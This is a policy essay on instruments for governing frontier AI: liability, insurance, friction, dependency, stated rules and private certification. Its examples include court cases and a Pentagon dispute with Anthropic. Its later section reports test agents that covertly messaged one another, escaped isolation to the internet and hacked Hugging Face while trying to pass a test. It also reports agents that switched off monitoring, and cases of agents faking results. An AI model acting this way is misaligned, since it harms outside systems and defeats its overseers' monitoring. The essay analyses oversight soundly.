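These controls are most useful if a dangerous model always requires a huge training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why regulators found this assumption convenient. Only a few rich companies could afford the largest initial training (pretraining) runs, so a threshold such as the European Union's 10²⁵ operations covered the models that mattered without burdening other developers.

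Caputo argued that this was ending as developers ran short of good training text and turned to "reasoning" methods, which rely on further training after pretraining and on more computing time before each answer. These methods escape a threshold based on training, and they could also let more companies reach the frontier by different routes.

Further training can take relatively little computing power. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, but only about 147,000, or 5 percent as much, for the further training that produced R1, a reasoning model built on V3. With 750 H100s, the limit in the November rule, a company could repeat V3's training in about five months and R1's further training in about eight days. Those figures leave out failed experiments, and leading developers have since used far more computing power for further training.

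Caputo's argument is stronger against thresholds for a single training run than against limits on chips. Longer reasoning uses more computing power per question, so a company with many customers needs more chips. Epoch finds that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months. The November rule counts the capacity a customer can use, whether for training or running models, so it would still apply to a company that had stopped large training runs.

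A limit on chips does much less to restrict people who need only one good copy of a model. Once a developer has published the weights, someone can run them or retrain them for a narrow purpose on a few dozen chips or fewer, far below any of these thresholds.

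## Can government by unstated means be lawful and accountable?

A government that can steer a company through its suppliers may not have the right to do so. Critics argue that people are entitled to know what the state asks of them, to contest it, and to decide whether to comply. A constraint built into a price, a design or a supplier's terms can deny them all three. The risk is greatest when officials work through a third party, because the person they constrain may never hear from the government.

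### Knowing, contesting and choosing

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a government that wants to rule by law must make its rules public. The rules must also be general, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey. They must apply to future conduct, and officials must act as the rules say. Fuller saw meeting these requirements as the government's side of a bargain, since people have good reason to obey a government only if it tells them its rules and keeps to them.

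Suppose a town wants teenagers to leave a park at night. It could post a closing time, which a teenager could read, ask the council to change, or ignore. Or it could install a Mosquito, a device used in Britain that makes an unpleasant high-pitched noise. The teenagers would not be told what the town wants or why, and would have no charge to contest. Few people over 25 can hear the noise, so most voters are unlikely to complain about it. Cheng sees this as the political danger of structure. When the police enforce an unpopular law, people protest and demand its repeal, but they can hardly organise against a control they haven't noticed.

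The legal scholar Roger Brownsword is more concerned with choice. He contrasts rules, which set out what people ought to do, with "technological management", which leaves them unable to do anything else. A driver acts well by choosing to slow down because children live nearby, but a car that can't go any faster removes that choice. Brownsword fears that people in a community that relies on such controls will have too few chances to do the right thing for the right reason. Disobedience can also improve the law. Rosa Parks could refuse to give up her seat on an Alabama bus in 1955 because the segregation law relied on her obedience.

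Cheng considers this the most fundamental liberty objection because structure works by removing the choice to disobey, so no design can answer it. He concedes that using structure more widely would require democratic values to shift from individual rights towards the welfare of the community.

### Are stated rules any better?

Stated rules often fail Fuller's test too. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, and the police can stop 20 of them. Drivers can't tell from the published limit who will be punished, because the officers decide that, and may do so unfairly. Cheng calls this "vagueness in practice". A speed hump at least avoids unfair selection by treating every driver alike.

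The law behind a structural measure can also be public. Congress debated tax withholding, employees can see the deduction on their payslips, and opponents of withholding on interest got it repealed within a year. Cheng therefore responds to the objection that structural measures are invisible by calling for transparency and public participation. This is only a partial answer, because a council could vote openly to install the Mosquito, which drives teenagers away with a high-pitched noise, and those teenagers would still have no vote.

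The objection about choice does not apply to liability, which leaves a company free to act and pay, or to most friction, which leaves people free to act if they make the extra effort. Cheng adds that people's choices depend heavily on opportunity, so a government behaves almost unethically when it leaves a temptation in place and punishes those who give in. Brownsword's concern is also with human beings. A cloud company has no moral character to develop, so the state does not injure it in that way by making a violation impossible. But the company still has a strong claim to know and answer the case against it, because officials can be wrong about a company as easily as about a person.

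Another objection is that freedom depends on control being difficult, since governments will regulate too much if it is easy. Cheng replies that passing a law nobody enforces is even easier, and that designing a good structure takes work. His reply is persuasive for mailboxes and payroll systems, but much less so for dependency, because an official who supervises a bank can put pressure on the bank's customers with a telephone call.

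### Pressing banks and insurers

In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Maria Vullo, who then headed New York's financial regulator, afterwards wrote to banks and insurers urging them to consider how dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA) and similar groups might harm their reputations. The NRA alleged that she also privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that her department would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Several insurers cut ties with the NRA.

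In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the right to free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power over a business to punish somebody else's views. Some of the insurance sold through the NRA broke New York law, and the Court accepted that Vullo could act against it, but she had allegedly used that power to punish the NRA for its views.

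The NRA had to bring the case itself, because an insurer has little reason to fight its own regulator over one customer. In July 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

Operation Choke Point is a harder case because it had a legitimate target. In 2013 the Justice Department began investigating banks and payment companies that it suspected of handling money for fraudulent merchants, and it sent them more than 50 subpoenas. The reasoning was much the same as in the campaign against spammers' banks.

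Bank supervisors published a list of merchants associated with risky payments. The list included lawful sellers of guns, tobacco and pornography alongside fraudulent schemes. Payday lenders, who make small, expensive loans, complained that banks were closing their accounts without accusing them of anything. The supervisors withdrew the list in 2014.

Investigators disagreed about what had happened. Staff of a House committee accused the Justice Department of cutting lawful businesses off from banking, while the department's own ethics office found no professional misconduct. The disagreement is hard to settle because a bank might not explain why it closed an account, and a supervisor's spoken hint leaves no record. In 2015 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the supervisors, began requiring its staff to put any recommendation to close an account in writing, a modest reform that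 gave later investigators a record to examine.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

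On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February, and the government then took four measures. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports how a second court ruled on the last of them.

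| Measure | Legal power | Who had to act | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post, 27 February | None cited | All federal agencies, by ceasing to use Anthropic's products | Agencies that carried it out acted unlawfully |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | None, as the government later conceded | All military contractors, by ending any business with Anthropic | Unlawful |
| First designation, 3 March | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Pentagon and contractors, for national security systems | Unlawful and permanently blocked |
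| Second designation, 3 March | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Pentagon and contractors, for Pentagon contracts | Upheld, by two judges to one |

These measures gave orders to agencies and contractors. None ordered Anthropic to change its terms, but they made keeping those terms more expensive. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue as a result.

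Anthropic knew what the Pentagon wanted, but not why the Pentagon considered the company a security risk. The letter it received on 4 March gave only the conclusion. The reasons were in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, and Anthropic learned of them only through its lawsuit. According to Anthropic's (2026) brief in the second case, the company received a formal determination on 19 March, dated 3 March.

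The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government stopped making this claim in court. One exchange of letters beforehand could have corrected the mistake. Congress had also required Hegseth to explain which milder measures he had considered, and he did not do so.

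The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", yet the day after the designation he wrote to the company that a deal was "very close". The judge cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a contract dispute involved no protected speech. She also concluded from the government's filings that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures merely by accepting the Pentagon's terms. If she is right, the measures failed Fuller's requirement that people be able to obey the rules.

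Contractors were also unsure what they were allowed to do. Hegseth's post forbade them "any commercial activity with Anthropic". But according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers said in court that the first designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. By then, more than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it.

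The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a different view of the second designation on 25 September. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the 2018 act covers risks from "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, whatever Anthropic intended. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy, though the facts were much the same as those before the California judge.

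The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not relying on a tool that may refuse an order, and neither court said it had to keep buying Claude. The California judge's interim order (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The dispute was about the penalties beyond the loss of business.

The most worrying part of the D.C. Circuit's decision is its treatment of procedure. The Pentagon skipped steps that the 2018 act required before it could exclude Anthropic, and the majority called this a harmless error. Five weeks earlier, the same court had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. In that case, the court said it could not presume that a chance to reply beforehand would have made no difference. The majority in Anthropic's case did rely on a risk that doesn't depend on Michael's mistake,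 which is that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit what the Pentagon can do with it. Even so, officials have less reason to hear a company first if skipping the hearing has no consequences.

Anthropic did get judicial review. Companies excluded under the 2018 act have 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The California judge blocked the first three measures within a month, but her final judgment took six months. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, describing the harm as "relatively contained", according to MeriTalk. Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude remain exposed in the meantime.

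### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Far less is certain about the reported suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Readers commenting on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter, describe losing access to the model about half an hour after "export controls came down". One commenter, who mentions long experience in government, says a senior Commerce Department official had found "a rather twisted" basis in the export regulations for a one-off letter. These comments can't establish what the department ordered, why, or even whether it sent a letter.

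The Commerce Department can send the type of letter that the commenter describes, telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter binds only the company that receives it, and the department doesn't have to publish it. In August 2022 the department sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD about their most powerful chips, and the public found out because Nvidia told its investors. The department published general rules six weeks later.

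If the department did use such a letter against Fable 5, Anthropic would have had fewer ways to challenge it than it had against the Pentagon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the usual public consultation and from the ordinary law under which courts review agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Its customers, who lost a service without being accused of anything, would have found it even harder to bring a case.

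The government may have had good reasons to act quickly. A government that learns a model can break into power stations shouldn't have to wait months for a hearing before it acts. But if it gives no reasons even afterwards, nobody outside government can tell whether it was responding to a real emergency, making a mistake or acting on a grudge.

### What would make such an instrument accountable?

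Officials should use a power only if a published law grants it and defines its purpose, and they should use it only for that purpose. Vullo had the power to enforce insurance law, but her alleged offer to Lloyd's fails this test because it used that power for another purpose. Hegseth's post also fails, because no law gave him the power to order contractors to shun Anthropic.

Officials should also put their action in writing and give their reasons to the people it restricts and to the bank, insurer or contractor that carries it out. They should normally do this before the action takes effect. American courts allow an exception where a warning would defeat the purpose, as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before the government freezes it.

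The party that bears the constraint must be able to start a review by someone independent of the officials who imposed it. It can't rely on the intermediary to seek review, since a bank will usually drop a customer rather than fight its supervisor. The review must also be quick. If a mistaken suspension costs a developer $20 million a day, a hearing within ten days would limit the loss to $200 million, while a six-month wait would raise it to about $3.6 billion. In an emergency, the government could act first under an order that lapses after ten days unless a judge extends it.

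Some details can stay secret. A DNA supplier that published which sequences its software misses would help criminals, and tax auditors don't announce whose returns they will examine. Lawmakers can still state openly in the law that screening or auditing takes place, and an independent inspector can check the secret part. An honest customer whom the software wrongly stops also needs someone to appeal to.

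Liability meets these conditions most easily, because a company that contests a claim doesn't pay until a court has heard both sides. Friction can meet them if the government announces it and allows exceptions. Dependency has the worst record, although a published rule helps. Under the November 2026 rule on renting chips, for example, companies know where the limit is, but the exemption for export decisions still leaves them few grounds to challenge the rule in court.

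## Which instruments should be combined, and with what rules?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works best when companies know more than the regulator, can pay and expect to be sued. It is also often cheaper to run, because courts are needed only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit even careful companies.

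The tests conflict for frontier developers. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns, and many victims couldn't prove who harmed them, which favours rules. Neither approach is clearly cheaper to run, because a regulator would have only a handful of companies to inspect but would need inspectors with skills that those companies pay very highly for.

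The conflict is worst for new dangers, because regulators are least able to write good rules about them and some would be catastrophes that no developer could pay for. Small harms can also fail Shavell's tests. A developer could easily compensate a customer whose files its agent deleted, but few people will sue over a $300 loss.

### Using liability and rules together

Shavell showed in a second 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, that a government can do better by combining liability and regulation than by using either alone. Suppose a regulator supervises two AI laboratories and can't tell which is more dangerous. Each could install basic containment for $10 million a year and add monitoring for another $20 million. At the safer laboratory, containment would prevent $30 million of expected harm a year and monitoring another $10 million. At the more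 dangerous one, containment would prevent $90 million and monitoring another $100 million. Each laboratory expects to pay for only 30 percent of the harm it causes, because some victims won't sue and its assets are limited.

| Policy | Safer laboratory installs | More dangerous laboratory installs | Harm prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Nothing | Both | $160 million |
| Rule requiring containment | Containment | Containment | $100 million |
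| Rule requiring both | Both | Both | $170 million |
| Liability, plus a rule requiring containment | Containment | Both | $180 million |

Under liability alone, the safer laboratory won't spend $10 million on containment to save $9 million in damages, but the rule requires it to. Liability then gives the more dangerous laboratory a reason to go beyond the rule and add monitoring, which costs it $20 million and saves it $30 million. Adding liability also allows the rule to be more lenient. Without liability, a regulator would do better to require monitoring everywhere, even though the safer laboratory doesn't need it.

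The advantage disappears if obeying the rule protects a company from lawsuits. The more dangerous laboratory would then do nothing beyond containment, and the gain would fall to $100 million.

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990) similarly concluded that, under negligence, companies unsure how much care a court will demand may take too little, and that a rule can set a minimum. These results are theoretical. Where governments have used both instruments, as with American oil tankers after 1990, researchers have had trouble measuring what each contributed.

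### Private regulators that developers must hire

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a combination of instruments that would require less technical knowledge from the government. They think governments can't write technical rules for AI fast enough, and that leaving the job to industry standards bodies lets private engineers settle political questions. They also find the existing standards lacking in substance. One international standard requires a company to adopt an AI policy, set its own objectives and assess its impacts, but leaves all the technical detail to the company.

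Under their plan, the government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments or a low rate of accidents with self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve that outcome, and companies would have to hire one of them. A private regulator of banks might require automatic access to samples of their transactions and test their AI systems itself. Private regulators would also take over some of the work that developers now do internally, such as trying to provoke models into harmful answers. Clark works for Anthropic, which the plan would regulate.

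The government would have to know what outcome it wants and whether a private regulator delivers it, but not how the regulator does so. This is realistic for bank fraud, which happens every day, so officials could compare fraud among the clients of two private regulators after a few months. Catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison, so officials would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise the plan is meant to make unnecessary.

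A developer could not opt out without giving up the country's market, but it could still choose the most lenient regulator, a risk Weil raises about private auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by auditing the regulators.

### Certification that developers can decline

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Developers that declined to take part would remain under ordinary tort law. Private bodies might require developers to check their training data for security problems, watch for illicit requests and give the government models to test before release. Dean Ball argues that complete control of AI development isn't achievable and that governments should aim for "a modicum of order". He was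 a fellow at Fathom, which promotes such schemes, when he wrote the paper.

In the example of the two laboratories, Ball's protection would do little damage if certification were demanding. If both laboratories joined and certification required monitoring as well as containment, the gain would fall only from $180 million to $170 million. If certification required only containment, the gain would fall to $100 million. The plan therefore depends on private bodies competing for clients without lowering their standards, and Ball includes safeguards meant to keep those standards from slipping.

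Most developers would probably join a certification scheme that cost $50 million a year and saved them $200 million in expected damages. But a developer would opt out if it believed that it was two months from a system worth $100 billion to whoever builds it first, and that an audit would delay it by three months. Leicht makes this objection in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*. He accepts that such cases are unusual but thinks that many of the ways AI could go badly wrong are concentrated in them.

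Leicht would keep a government agency with the power to intervene before a system is released. He worries that officials would let their own expertise decline once private bodies handled the everyday work. He also expects some developers to claim that their secrets are too sensitive for a private auditor, which could exempt favoured companies from rules that apply to everyone else.

His last objection is that developers would join to escape lawsuits, so a government that made tort law more reasonable would weaken their reason to join. Although Ball regards tort enforcement as something like a casino, his plan works only if developers continue to fear it.

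### Rules for companies instead of models

Neither plan specifies which developers the law should cover. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models of its time. The threshold is also hard to define, because officials would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training text.

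Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. To identify them, the state would mostly need company accounts, which auditors already check. The law would then apply to everything the company does, including research it never releases and its protection against theft or sabotage by staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say exactly what these companies should have to do. They think the main task for now is to help the public and the government find out how large the risks are.

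A covered company could not opt out, but small companies would fall outside the law. This is a gap, because a small company can cheaply retrain a published model. A large developer might also try to move spending to a partner or subsidiary, so the law would have to count affiliated companies' spending together.

### The argument that AI is too large to regulate

The economist Jason Potts thinks all the usual instruments are aimed at the wrong kind of thing. In *Governing Hyperobjects*, Potts (2025) argues that AI as a whole is becoming a hyperobject, the philosopher Timothy Morton's term for something so spread out in time and space that nobody can see the whole of it, such as global warming.

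In Potts's view, a regulator works like a thermostat. It measures what a system does, compares this with a target and corrects it. To do so, it must stand outside the system and have a reliable model of it, but he argues that nobody is outside AI and nobody can model it fully. He concludes that taxes, liability and advance rules can't contain AI, because they assume separate objects and traceable causes. He proposes that people and machines work out rules together and build them into the software, for example as programs that carry out agreements automatically.

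The argument is stronger for AI's overall effect on jobs or politics than for a particular accident. Potts accepts that people can locate and regulate an individual AI system. His example of a regulator that works by measurement and correction is a central bank, which is inside the economy it manages and has only a rough model of it. Conventional instruments haven't stopped global warming, but they have helped. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes and found that most had reduced emissions, with significant reductions ranging from 5 to 21 percent.

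Potts doesn't test his alternative. Rules built into software can fail as well, and OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is a good example.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test, though no human had told them to. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators.

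OpenAI missed several warnings. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and had also seen other agents reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July OpenAI's security team repaired the affected software and restarted the tests without understanding what the messages meant.

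OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

#### Liability

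Hugging Face has demanded $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, but it may struggle to prove that much loss. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. Ordinary damages would cover what the attack cost Hugging Face, but not the risk that similar agents could have broken into a hospital. Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to cover that risk.

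Schneier also asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. A jury convicted the worm's author, but he had meant it to enter other people's computers. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the Act requires intent and that nobody at OpenAI intended this attack. It suggests that negligence may fit better, since OpenAI chose to run capable models with some safeguards off in a setting that failed to contain them. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks when, if ever, recklessly releasing such a system should be a crime.

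Before the attack, the threat of damages gave OpenAI only a weak reason to monitor these tests. Even if it had foreseen a 1 percent chance of a $100 million claim, removing that risk would have been worth only $1 million to the company. Liability could not stop or limit the attack while it was under way.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details. It seeks $2,500 per violation and wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the per-violation penalties would total only $200,000, but it could count violations differently. OpenAI replied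 that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

California's suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That order could matter more than the money. The state is using liability to obtain an explicit rule, though a judge would write it for one company, four months after the attack.

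#### Insurance

An insurer could have made monitoring a condition of cover, but an annual questionnaire might not have revealed that OpenAI didn't monitor these tests. OpenAI could truthfully have answered that it monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. An insurer that received security alerts as they occurred could have asked on 27 June why the test was still running.

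After the attack, an insurer could pay Hugging Face and raise OpenAI's premium. The $300 million of AI cover that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025 would be enough to pay the $100 million demand, if the policy applies to tests with safeguards off. An insurer that covers other AI developers could use what it learned to require better containment from them.

#### Friction

Friction is weak against software that can keep trying. Blocking internet access was supposed to stop the agents, but OpenAI says they rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. A human tester would probably have given up on those. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

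Friction might have worked better on OpenAI's staff. If restarting the tests in July had required a senior manager's approval, staff would have had time to ask what other teams had seen, and someone might have connected the warnings from May with the repairs.

After the attack, friction hindered the victim, Hugging Face. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI tools, which refused because they couldn't distinguish Hugging Face from an attacker. It had to use GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, to review more than 17,000 actions. The refusals would have hindered a victim that couldn't run its own model much more.

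#### Dependency

A law could have required OpenAI to prove that its testing was secure in order to receive computing power, but this would have helped only if somebody had inspected the tests beforehand. A cloud company would have had trouble distinguishing the agents' permitted hacking from unpermitted hacking as it happened.

Hadfield's registration scheme for frontier models would let the government halt sales of a model by suspending its registration. But the model mainly responsible for this attack was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so there were no sales to halt. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach would suit such a model better.

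Hugging Face had some leverage of its own, since the agents needed working credentials to use its services. It could cancel those credentials without knowing who the attacker was, but only after it noticed the attack.

#### A stated rule

A rule requiring developers to monitor every test of a model with strong hacking abilities would have addressed the problem most directly. A legislature could have written it without knowing about the particular software flaws, some of which nobody had discovered. OpenAI already had the monitoring system, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That version may do better than the one OpenAI had in July, because OpenAI has since improved it with the attack in mind.

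Monitoring alone would not have been enough, because staff let the test continue after the alert in June. The rule would also have to specify when staff must stop a test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm.

OpenAI also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. It also rewards models in training for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

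OpenAI set these stated rules for itself and can change them. By the end of August it faced Hugging Face's demand, a subpoena from Alabama and a great deal of bad publicity, so nobody outside the company can say how much the threat of liability influenced the rules. The monitoring rule may also need replacing soon. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI found in the autumn that some agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

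A rule could also have given outsiders more say in the investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days at OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excluded the missed warnings in May and June and the company's slow discovery of its own responsibility. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping tests or faking results, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

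### The instruments compared

The table sets out what each instrument demands of the government and where it tends to break down.

| Instrument | What the government must know | How fast it works | Whom it reaches | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Who caused the harm and how large it was | Deters beforehand if companies foresee the harm; pays months or years later | Companies that victims can identify and that can pay | Victims can't prove their case, or the harm exceeds the company's assets |
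| Insurance | How much cover to require and whether insurers can pay | When a policy begins or renews, or sooner if the insurer monitors its client | Companies that need cover | Insurers exclude the risk or ask too few questions |
| Friction | Which act to slow down | At once, when it is in place | Everyone who attempts the act, honest or not | Technology makes the effort cheap |
| Dependency | Which input users can't replace and who controls it | Within days if the supplier cuts users off | Everyone who relies on the supplier | Users find a substitute, or the supplier can't see violations |
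| Stated rule | Which precaution or result to require | Before the harm, but only after lawmakers have written it | Every company within its definition | Companies satisfy the wording alone, or the technology changes |
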